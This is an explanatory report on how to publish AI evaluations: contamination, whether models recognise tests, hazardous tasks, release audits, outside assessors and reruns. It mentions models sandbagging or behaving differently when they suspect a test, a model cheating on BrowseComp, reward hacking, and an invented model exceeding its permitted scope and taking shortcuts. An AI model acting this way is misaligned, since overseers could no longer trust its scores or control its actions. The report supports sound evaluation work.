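An older model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared can help check the first assumption, because it can't have trained on them. If it solves 28 public tasks and 24 private ones, the public tasks seem to be about 4 points easier, which leaves 11 points for contamination. But this estimate combines the uncertainty in four scores, and treating them as independent gives an interval from about −7 to 29 points. Comparing the two models task by task would probably narrow that interval.

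Finding no significant difference in scores between two small task sets is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. With 100 tasks in each set, a true gap of 15 points would reach statistical significance only about 60 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap, the developer would need roughly 1,400 tasks in each set, and almost no agent benchmark is that large.

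Even a clear gap doesn't show what caused it. The model may have trained on the tasks, on discussions of them, or on thousands of imitations that its developer made to raise the score. A developer that keeps its results private could still publish the gap and the interval without the two scores, but outsiders would have to trust that the gap and interval are correct.

### Whether models recognise a test

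A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose if it expects a high score to have consequences it dislikes. Evaluators can check whether a model recognises a test by reading its output and reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses models that recognise the test without mentioning it. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. This second method probably overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

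OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested in 52 percent of these samples and in none from the comparison runs. It still answered the questions correctly. A model can evidently suspect a test without changing its answers, and only an evaluator with access to its reasoning would have known.

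Recent models recognise many well-known tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors. These scores depend on which real transcripts the researchers use. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, so a different mix of conversations could change the ranking. Li and colleagues released software that works with any Inspect evaluation, which a developer could use to check how recognisable its tasks are before publishing them.

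Models also recognize tests run with Petri, Anthropic's public auditing tool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared Petri with a version that AISI staff had adapted by inspecting the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copying its tools and context management. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the adapted version less test-like 74 percent of the time. On ordinary coding tasks, models could barely distinguish the adapted version from the staff's real use of Claude Code, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time. Models were much better at distinguishing it from real use in scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

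Clues that a model is being tested can come from the environment or from the task itself. Implausible tool output is an environmental clue that better software can remove. A request to retrain a model so that it stops protecting itself is a task clue, because it is unusual wherever it appears. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, but that it does less damage if the same requests also occur in real use, since the model would be suspicious there too.

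In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the environmental clues. A *realism classifier*, a specially prompted model, reads whatever the auditor is about to send and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds, adding specific names and places and deleting phrases that suggested nobody was watching. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced the rate of voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent. These reductions are relative, so a model that voiced suspicion in 20 of every 100 conversations would do so in 10 or 11 with both changes.

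The company measured only the suspicion that models expressed. Ivanov, a researcher who has built similar tests, commented that models still identify the new transcripts as tests when asked. Later measurements support him. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a Petri transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript about 50 percent of the time.

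The researchers tried two improvements. In the first, *critique refinement*, a copy of the model under test criticises each message the auditor drafts, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy chooses the most realistic version. The second, Dish, is an add-on that Anthropic announced with Petri 3.0 in May 2026. It puts the model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, so its system prompt and tools are genuine. The table shows how often each model chose the Petri transcript. The two pairs of columns come from different scenarios.

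| Model | Standard Petri, all scenarios (%) | With critique refinement (%) | Standard Petri, coding scenarios (%) | With Dish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both techniques help, but every figure here is far below 50 percent. Ahlqvist and colleagues got the best results on coding scenarios by combining the two. Critique refinement also changes what the test measures. Conversations drifted away from the scenarios in the seeds, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms often strayed from the scenario's purpose. The refined conversations drew more worrying behaviour from the two Claude models and Gemini, and less from GPT-5.5.

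None of these experiments shows that models recognise Petri because it is public. AISI's version did better because staff had copied a real product closely, which would presumably have worked whether or not they published it. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would need to build two equally realistic sets of tasks and publish only one before a model is trained. Without such a comparison, evaluation awareness is a weaker reason than contamination for keeping tasks private.

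Companies have a better case for withholding the materials that make a test realistic. Anthropic found that, in reward-hacking scenarios, giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases raised the share of its transcripts that passed as real from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Few companies would publish their internal code for this. They can publish a tool that accepts such materials and keep the materials private, but outsiders who use substitutes may then run a less realistic test than the company did.

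### Tasks that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a question can do harm even if no model ever answers it. If a question asks why a step in a laboratory procedure failed, readers can learn from the answer key how to avoid that failure. A cyber task built on an unpatched flaw in real software is close to a working exploit when published with its solution.

This harm doesn't show up in a score, so evaluators have to look for it before release. Experts can read each item and its answer and ask whether a capable reader would learn anything they couldn't easily find elsewhere. They also need to review the set as a whole, because many harmless facts can be more useful once collected and checked. Evaluators have good reason to be cautious with doubtful cases, because they can publish a withheld item later but can't take back a published one.

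The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so anyone can check it for errors. WMDP was filtered to remove sensitive material before release and deliberately omits the most dangerous knowledge, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model has that knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, gets closer to real laboratory work, with 322 questions about practical virology problems. Access to the questions is controlled, and the full set is not public. The Virology Capabilities Test reports that expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own areas. Most readers can't check the answer key, which matters when experts score so low, because the questions may be very hard or some of the official answers may be wrong.

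Developers sometimes keep biology questions private for reasons other than hazard. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, tests everyday research skills such as reading papers and interpreting figures. FutureHouse kept about a fifth of the questions private to monitor contamination. A developer that withholds biology questions should say whether the reason is contamination or hazard, because questions withheld for contamination can be published when they are retired, but hazardous ones often can't.

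### Five ways to release tasks

A developer can publish every task and put a *canary string*, a long random code, in each file, as TerminalBench does. AI companies can then search their training data for the code and discard any file that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a model to complete the code, since a model that succeeds has probably trained on files that contain it. Full release lets outsiders check everything, but the canary string is weak protection. It depends on companies filtering their data, which OpenAI urges them to do strictly, and it fails when someone copies a task into a blog post without the code. It also does nothing about hazardous content, because people can still read the files.

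MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a practice set and a hidden test set for AILuminate, which grades how well chatbots resist harmful requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Version 1.0 has 12,000 prompts in each set, and MLCommons has put 1,200 of the practice prompts online for anyone to use. Companies can prepare for the test without seeing the prompts that determine their grade. Outsiders can judge the general style of the prompts, but they can't reproduce an official grade or find out whether it depended on a few unfair prompts. They have to trust MLCommons to notice problems like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

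OpenAI released BrowseComp with its questions and answers encrypted, and included the password in the same file so that the test code could decrypt them. This keeps readable answers away from programs that collect web pages for training, but a person, or an agent that can browse and run code, can still decrypt them. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp as an example of a model using its knowledge that it was being tested to cheat.

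A developer can also withhold the password, but then outsiders can't check the encrypted tasks until the developer releases it. Once they have the password, they can confirm that the developer didn't change the tasks after seeing the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that withholding either the questions or the answers reduces the risk of contamination. If the developer encrypts only the answers, outsiders can still see whether the questions are clear, but they can also solve the questions and post their own answers.

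**Access on request.** The owner decides who may see the tasks and can keep a list of who has them, so this is the only one of the five arrangements that suits hazardous tasks that outsiders need to inspect. The Virology Capabilities Test works roughly this way. Approved researchers can look for errors, but everyone else has to rely on them and may not know whether the owner refused access to its critics. Each new recipient could also leak the tasks.

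Developers can publish their method for generating tasks and create new tasks for each run. Petri's seeds are public, but its auditor writes a new conversation every time, so there is no fixed transcript to memorise. The developer of the locked-archive task could likewise publish a program that creates an archive with a new password, file layout and flag for each run. Outsiders can inspect the program, but they can't see the tasks behind a score unless the developer saves them, and one batch may be harder than another. Anyone can also generate thousands of archives and train a model on them. If the same trick opens every archive, changing the flag gives little protection.

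Jay, the head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests that anyone choosing between these arrangements ask whether it would be acceptable for leading AI companies to train on the test. It may not be for advanced mathematics, but a developer may want them to train on a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty. Jay's question works well for contamination but doesn't cover hazardous content, which needs a separate decision about each item.

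The locked-archive tasks use techniques that security students learn, so the developer's main concern would be contamination. The developer could publish a random half of them with a canary string, keep the other half hidden, and run the comparison described earlier on each new model. Like any sample, the public half would show outsiders the kind of skill the developer is worried about. Each year the developer could write a new hidden set and publish the old one. Outsiders could then find the broken tasks, though only after the developer had relied on them for a year.

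## Checking what a release reveals about the developer's models

A developer that keeps its scores private can still accidentally disclose a lot about its models. A prompt in the harness might include a warning about a mistake that only an unreleased model makes, or a folder of example logs might contain pages of the model's reasoning. Once the developer has decided which tasks, settings and graders to publish, someone needs to review the package for what a competent rival could learn from it.

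### How to run the audit

The auditor should start from the exact files to be released, because a team's own list tends to omit some. These files include the commit history (the record of every past change to the code), container images, documentation and example logs. For each one, the auditor asks what a rival could infer about the developer's training data, training method, reward design (what the developer rewards a model for during reinforcement learning), products, unreleased models and known weaknesses.

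"Sensitive" is not a useful answer. The auditor should write down the conclusion a rival would draw, and then ask whether the developer would have written the file differently if that conclusion were false. In terms of probability:

odds after seeing the file = odds before × (chance of this file if the conclusion is true / chance of this file if it is false)

Code that retries a failed request would look the same however the developer trained its models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a rival learns nothing from it. Suppose instead that a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance the developer is about to launch an agent that controls phones, then finds a tool for tapping a phone screen in the harness. If a developer with such plans is 20 times as likely to have written that tool as one without them, the rival's odds go from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69 percent. Nobody knows these ratios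 exactly, but guessing them helps the developer avoid treating every file as equally dangerous.

The auditor also asks whether the rival could learn the same thing more easily, for example by paying for the model and trying it, and whether the knowledge would save the rival any work. The developer can then publish the file, edit it, hold it back until a model or product launches, or withhold it permanently.

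Two people should probably check the release separately. Someone who works on the models will notice revealing details that an outsider would miss, but may also overestimate what the release gives away, because the files remind them of things they already know. A reviewer from another team, with only the package and a web browser, can better judge what a rival could infer.

### What rivals have tried to take

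Competitors have already tried to copy leading models, and what they sought is a rough guide to which parts of a release matter. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they wanted material for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

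| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic made the identifications itself, based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, none of which outsiders can check. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that people associated with Moonshot were linked to an attempt to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered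 no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

DeepSeek's grading requests are the most relevant to evaluation. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the rubrics, but developers normally include them in the prompt. If DeepSeek did so, it already had rubrics and wanted Claude's judgment in applying them.

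As Anthropic describes them, all three campaigns worked by collecting outputs from the model, and none depended on published evaluation code. The logs are the part of an evaluation release most similar to what these companies collected.

### Framework code and task sets

Generic framework code is usually safe to publish. In the locked-archive example, the same task ran on company A's model and company B's model with only the model name changed, so nothing in the task depended on how either company trained its model. Leaks in such code tend to be incidental, such as an internal codename in a list of permitted models or the address of a private server in a configuration file. Searching the package for internal names will catch many of these.

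The code may also contain an option that customers never see, such as one for turning off a model's safeguards. Before removing it, the auditor should check what is already public. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to the model's raw reasoning for an evaluation. A rival would therefore learn little from finding a similar option in OpenAI's code.

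A rival can see from a task set what the developer considers worth measuring. This is seldom much of a secret for a cyber evaluation. The tasks reveal more if the developer chose them because its model fails them. OpenAI did this openly when it published ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 gets wrong. A similar list of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse would help attackers more than competitors. Drawing the public tasks at random from a larger set, as suggested in the previous section, also stops readers from treating them as a list of failures.

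Tasks reveal training data only if the developer also trains on them, or on others from the same source. A program that generates locked archives for a test can also generate them for reinforcement learning, and a developer that uses it for both would reveal part of its training material by publishing the program. That material would be useful to rivals, since Anthropic says some distillers want a model to write the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

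### Prompts, tools and elicitation settings

A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can contain most of a product's design. Willison (2025) was struck by a tutoring feature that an AI company had built entirely with a system prompt, which told the model to guide students towards an answer and never do their homework for them. A competitor that obtained the prompt before launch could have copied the feature almost at once.

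Prompts can also reveal a model's past failures. An instruction not to edit the test files reveals little, because any engineer who has read about reward hacking might add it. An instruction not to try the same password more than twice is more specific, and a reader would reasonably guess that some model kept retrying passwords. The auditor can ask the person who wrote each instruction why they added it.

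If the harness is already a product, the audit only needs to cover the differences between the product and the version used for testing. Users install Claude Code on their own computers, for example, where they can inspect its requests as AISI's staff did.

Elicitation settings can give clues to a model's abilities, as the step limit in the invented elicitation record did. The same record's threshold for summarising old turns, 130,000 tokens, would suggest that the model's context window is somewhat larger. To avoid this, the developer can let users choose such settings and supply defaults that suit an open-weight model.

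### Keeping the harness private with Dish

Dish, the add-on for Petri that tests a model inside a real coding agent, shows how a developer could publish a test while keeping the harness and system prompt private. Anthropic made this easier in Petri 3.0 by separating the auditor from the target, so that users can change one without touching the other. In standard Petri, the auditor writes the target's system prompt and invents its tools. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes what happens when a real harness takes over both jobs:

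1. The harness starts in a container with its own system prompt and tools, and the auditor sends it a first message.
2. When the model calls a tool, Dish usually intercepts the call, and the auditor makes up the result. Planning tools such as to-do lists run normally.
3. The harness also adds facts about its surroundings, such as the date and working folder. Dish finds these by their format and lets the auditor rewrite them to fit the scenario before the model sees them.

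Dish comes with three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. People can already install all three, so the public package doesn't contain anyone's secret harness. Users can also add others, so a developer could connect an internal harness on its own machines and publish only the scenarios and the judge's instructions.

The developer would still need to watch where information goes during a run. The auditor model receives the target's tool calls and the facts that the harness adds, and if another company hosts the auditor, that company receives them too. A full log may contain the private system prompt. The code that connects the harness to Dish could also reveal how the harness formats its added facts, since the format differs between harnesses and Dish has to recognise it. A developer with a harness worth hiding should use its own model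 as the auditor and keep the logs and connecting code private.

Outsiders who run the public version with Claude Code are testing a different system, so their findings may not apply to the developer's agent.

### Giving some guidance only to evaluators

OpenAI's public elicitation guidance applies to any company's model. For example, it asks evaluators to say whether they are measuring what a model can do, comparing several models, or testing safeguards, because each calls for a different harness. OpenAI gives the "specific maximum-elicitation guidance" mentioned earlier to evaluators privately. METR received a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex command-line tool is open source, but these instructions for getting the most out of it are not public.

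This seems a sensible place to divide the material, because the general advice would be much the same whatever OpenAI's models were like, while a setup guide may depend on how OpenAI trained them. But the division leaves readers of the resulting reports less informed. Someone who reads METR's account learns that the guide exists but not what it recommends. OpenAI wants reports to describe the harness and elicitation methods, subject to "security or confidentiality concerns", and it has considerable influence over what counts as confidential.

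### Rubrics

A rubric used only for testing shows what the developer's experts think a good answer contains. This may be useful to others, but it isn't evidence of how the developer trained its model. If the same rubric is also a training reward, a rival learns which behaviours the developer rewarded and how much weight it gave to each. The rubric may also help people who want to exploit the model. Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a model trained on a rubric can neglect whatever the rubric leaves out, so gaps in the rubric suggest where to look for faults.

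A developer that uses the same rubric for training and for a public test can't rely on keeping the training use secret. Suppose a rubric for security reports gives points for listing exactly three fixes in order of cost. If a rival asked the public model for a hundred reports and nearly all of them did this, training on the rubric would be a likely explanation. It is safer to write a separate rubric for the public test.

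Large sets of graded answers may be more useful to a rival than the rubric. DeepSeek apparently wanted Claude's judgments, and a file of 10,000 answers graded by a strong judge model would supply similar judgments for free. A developer that wants to show how its grader behaves can publish a few hundred grades, or use an open-weight judge, since anyone could generate its grades.

### Sample logs

Logs are usually the most revealing part of a release. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a model's private reasoning can contain information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. A developer that hides this reasoning from customers may still record it in internal test logs.

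The risk that a rival could copy a model from its logs depends partly on how many are published. Twenty sample runs of 100 turns each contain 2,000 exchanges, about 1/75 of the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek and probably too few to copy a model's general abilities. But if the developer published every log from ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, with runs of the same length, it would release 200,000 exchanges, more than DeepSeek's total. The logs would also include grades, so a rival could train on only the successful runs.

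Even twenty logs can reveal a result if the developer picks them at random, as with the answers used to calibrate a judge. Twelve successes would suggest a success rate of 60 percent, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the developer chooses ten successes and ten failures instead, it has to say so, or readers will think the model succeeds half the time.

Token counts may show how long the model's reasoning was even after the developer deletes the text. Timestamps can show how fast the model ran, which is a weak clue to its size because speed also depends on the hardware and how busy the hardware was.

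A log that records whole requests may also contain the model's encrypted reasoning. Some services send this reasoning to the customer's software as an unreadable block, which the software sends back with each request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes research from August 2026 that recovered readable reasoning from blocks issued by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers could no longer do this after the companies acknowledged their report. OpenAI also closed a route by which someone who held another user's block could recover its contents. The developer should still delete the blocks before publishing a log, because the log stays online and someone may find another way to read them.

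For most purposes, the developer can avoid all this by publishing logs from an open-weight model. Outsiders can use them to see what a normal run looks like and check their own set-up, although they won't learn how the developer's model fails.

### Version history and documentation

Deleting a file from a code repository normally leaves the old copy in the history. An early version may contain a private prompt, a log, or a comment such as "raise limit for the new model". Container images are built in layers, so a file deleted in a later layer can also survive in an earlier one. The dates of changes can suggest when the developer tested new models, for example if a cyber evaluation has a burst of changes in March and another in June.

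The simplest remedy is to copy the finished files into a new repository and rebuild the container from scratch. Outsiders then lose the record of how the test changed, so the developer should keep a changelog and number the versions. The developer needs to create the new repository and container before publication. Rewriting the history afterwards would break links from registers such as the one for Inspect Evals, which point to one exact version of a repository, and it would not recover anything others had already copied.

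The audit should check release notes as carefully as code. When Anthropic released Petri 2.0, it said that the realism classifier was similar in design to internal auditing tools mentioned in its system cards. A rival could conclude that the public classifier shows roughly how the private tools work. Anthropic presumably knew this, and users benefit from knowing that the design resembles one the company relies on. The audit should confirm that any such disclosure is deliberate.

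### What OpenAI's outside assessors could see and publish

A developer can also show private material to a few outsiders and control what they publish. OpenAI tried several such arrangements in 2026. Their terms show which details a company wants to protect when outsiders can see nearly everything.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an assessor creates by using those models. Assessors need written approval before they publish. Under this wording, a prompt or harness that an outside evaluator developed on an unreleased OpenAI model could be OpenAI's confidential information, at least for a time. An evaluator that hopes to open-source its methods should settle this before starting work.

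METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

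One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had much deeper access from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, say they could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and the prompts and settings of a system that monitors its agents. They also interviewed about a dozen staff. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the building.

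OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The assessors could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they expected more transparency in future. METR had better terms for an earlier exercise involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no further redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

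In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced further work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation's access depends on its assignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with staff. This list includes nearly everything a release audit tries to protect.

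Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish information that depends on conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

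Critics think OpenAI controls too much of the assessment process. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors can talk freely only to pre-approved staff and can't read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

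CNA reports that companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which is much the same worry as in a release audit. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact evidence, but Apollo can discuss the fact that something is missing. A developer that publishes only its method can likewise list every part it removes, not just jailbreaks, and say whether the omission is likely to change a user's score.

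### A worked audit

Larkfield, an invented company, wants to publish its locked-archive evaluation. It has used the test on an unreleased model with the codename Heron.

| Part | What a rival could infer | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework code | Nothing about training, but a list of models includes Heron | Publish without the name | The same code runs any model |
| 100 tasks chosen at random | Larkfield tests for attacks on archives and passwords | Publish | Its earlier system cards say so |
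| Eight tasks written after Heron attacked a computer outside the exercise | Heron has exceeded its permitted scope | Hold until Larkfield has reported the incident | Outsiders should get a proper account of it |
| Shell and Python tools | Nothing | Publish | Most agents have them |
| Phone-control tool | Larkfield is planning a phone agent | Remove | These tasks don't need it |
| System prompt | Heron repeats passwords that have failed | Replace with a plain prompt | The warning describes a fault in one model |
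| Elicitation record | Heron's working limits and the fixes that helped it | Publish a record for an open-weight model | The procedure is useful without Heron's settings |
| Flag check | Nothing | Publish | It only compares two strings |
| Rubric for the agent's written report | What Larkfield rewards in training | Withhold and write another | It is also a training reward |
| 20 logs from Heron | Its reasoning, speed and failures | Replace with open-weight logs | Users need an example, not Heron's outputs |
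| Version history | Old prompts, deleted logs and test dates | Start a new repository | Deleted files are still in the old one |

Larkfield can publish most of the method (the code, the flag check and the random half of the tasks) nearly unchanged. But three of the replacements change what outsiders measure. With the plain prompt, Heron might waste its steps on old passwords and score lower than it did in Larkfield's own tests. Someone using the new rubric could grade a report differently, and the open-weight settings may not suit other models. Larkfield should label each of these three as a substitute.

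The eight tasks raise a different problem, because a company could easily use an audit meant to prevent accidental disclosure to bury an embarrassing incident. Whoever runs the audit should pass anything that looks like a safety incident to the people responsible for reporting it. Staff who would be embarrassed by publication shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether to delay it.

### Whether harmless pieces add up

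An auditor who approves each file separately may miss what a rival could learn from all of them together. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Heron can take in a million tokens at once. The package contains five hints that it can: a high token budget, a task with an enormous text file, a large memory setting, a remark about long sessions, and the deletion of a tool for splitting files. Each hint is twice as likely to appear if Heron can do this as if it can't. Each is weak evidence by itself, but if the hints are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78 percent.

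Hints from one package often aren't independent. If Larkfield copied the budget, the memory setting and the remark from the same template, together they count as roughly one hint, and the rival's estimate reaches only 47 percent. Adding files with a ratio of 1 normally doesn't change the estimate, so a package's size alone doesn't make it dangerous.

However, two files that reveal nothing separately can reveal a model's results when combined. One might give a success rate for run 4471 without naming the model, while another lists run numbers with the models that Larkfield tested. The auditor should therefore search for names, dates and identifiers shared between files, including those in the company's earlier releases. Rivals can use AI agents to run the same search across thousands of files, so it is no longer safe to assume that nobody will bother.

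Larkfield could also test the whole package by putting 40 yes-or-no questions about its models to two groups of security researchers who don't work on those models. One group would have only public information, and the other would also have the package. If the first group got 55 percent right and the second 60 percent, the package would have added about 5 points. With one pooled answer per question from each group, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the test can detect a serious leak but can't rule out a small one. It also covers only the secrets Larkfield thought to ask about.

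It is fairer to ask anyone who objects to a release to name the combination of files that worries them, and what a rival would conclude from it, than to treat the mere possibility of a leak as decisive. Someone can always claim that an unknown combination might reveal something, so a developer that applied that standard would never publish anything. In this case the objectors could name both, and Larkfield would have to decide whether the secret is worth the loss to users. Removing three independent hints would leave the rival at 31 percent. If that is still too high, Larkfield can wait until Heron launches, when anyone can look up how much text it accepts.

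## Judging a safety claim when the method is public and the results are not

Suppose the invented company Larkfield launches its model Heron and announces that Heron solves under 20 percent of the company's locked-archive tasks. Larkfield has published the harness, the flag check and a random half of its 200 tasks, but keeps the exact score and the logs private. Heron is on sale, so anyone with an account can run the public tasks on it.

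### What outsiders can and can't find out

Outsiders can read the tasks and the grader, look for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, and run the test on Heron and its competitors. They can also judge whether the test is relevant. If all the archives had four-digit passwords, the score would be poor evidence about attacks on real companies.

Outsiders can't learn how an unreleased model scored, because they can't run the model. They also can't see runs that Larkfield discarded. Suppose Heron has a 24 percent chance of succeeding at each task, independent of the others. One run of 100 tasks then has about a 15 percent chance of scoring below 20 percent. If Larkfield makes five runs, the chance that at least one scores below 20 percent is about 54 percent. Larkfield could then quote only that run and still describe it accurately.

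Outsiders also don't know whether Larkfield used the version it published. The company could partly fix this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its log when it makes the claim. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The hash wouldn't reveal the score, but an assessor who saw the log later could use it to confirm that nobody had altered the log since the claim. Larkfield could still have hashed only the log from its best run, so it should also announce the number of runs in advance.

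### How to rerun the test

1. Fix the versions. The outsider records the exact versions of the tasks, harness, grader and framework, and asks Larkfield which ones it used. Batzner and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Two published scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the evaluation software.
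2. Match the model and its safeguards. The outsider should use a dated version of Heron, because a general name may point to whichever version is newest. If Larkfield switched Heron's safeguards off for its own test, the outsider probably can't do the same and should say so.
3. Match the budget. The outsider starts with Larkfield's limits on steps, tokens and submissions, and reports any run with higher limits separately.
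4. Read the logs. With 100 tasks, one person can read every success and a sample of the failures. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected, which successes they disqualified, and why.
5. Report the uncertainty. This includes the number of runs, the interval around the score, and anything in the first three steps that the outsider could not match.

Many groups can afford a rerun. AISI and Irregular reported an average of $10 a run for long cyber tasks. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 100 public tasks would cost about $1,000.

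### An example: 31 successes out of 100

An outsider runs the 100 public tasks once, and Heron solves 31. A common formula for the 95 percent interval around a success rate *p* from *n* tasks is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 31 out of 100, the interval runs from about 23 to 41 percent, which excludes 20. If Heron's true rate were 20 percent, it would solve 31 or more tasks in only about 0.6 percent of such runs.

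Larkfield's own figure may also come from a single run. If Heron solved 19 of 100 tasks in that run, the two scores differ by 12 points, with a standard error of 6.1. The interval for the difference runs from almost 0 to 24 points, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

Both calculations treat the tasks as a sample from a large supply of similar ones. If the claim concerns only these 100 tasks, chance may matter less. Suppose Heron always solves 20 of them, solves another 22 half of the time, and never solves the rest. Its scores would average 31, nearly always fall between 26 and 36, and never drop below 20. The outsider can measure this variation by repeating the test. For larger studies, NIST recommends considering a statistical model that allows for differences between questions. NIST tried such a model on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases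 it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Before calling the claim false, the outsider should try to exclude these explanations:

| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the run, and ask how many runs Larkfield made |
| A newer or different version of Heron | Rerun on the dated version that Larkfield tested |
| Refusals in Larkfield's run | Ask whether safeguards were on and how many tasks Heron refused |
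| A larger budget or more submissions | Use Larkfield's limits and count only the submissions it counted |
| Easier tasks in the public half | Ask how Larkfield chose them and whether its figure includes the private half |
| Answers found in training data or online | Search the logs for lookups, and try newly made archives |
| A more generous grader | Regrade the outputs with the version Larkfield used |
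| Shortcuts | Read the 31 successes |
| Broken tools in Larkfield's run | Ask for its error counts, or for an assessor to read its logs |

Arithmetic can settle some of these. If Larkfield's figure covers all 200 tasks, Heron solved at most 39 of them. Since 31 of those were public, it would have solved at most 8 of the private tasks. A random split would almost never produce such a gap, but Larkfield could have produced one by publishing its easier tasks.

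Extra submissions could explain the result more easily. If Heron had a 17 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt, it would have a 31 percent chance in two. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some tasks are too hard for Heron however often it tries.

Shortcuts could also change the conclusion. If the outsider found that Heron had copied the flag from a stray file in just four of its 31 successes, the corrected score would be 27 percent and its interval would include 20 percent.

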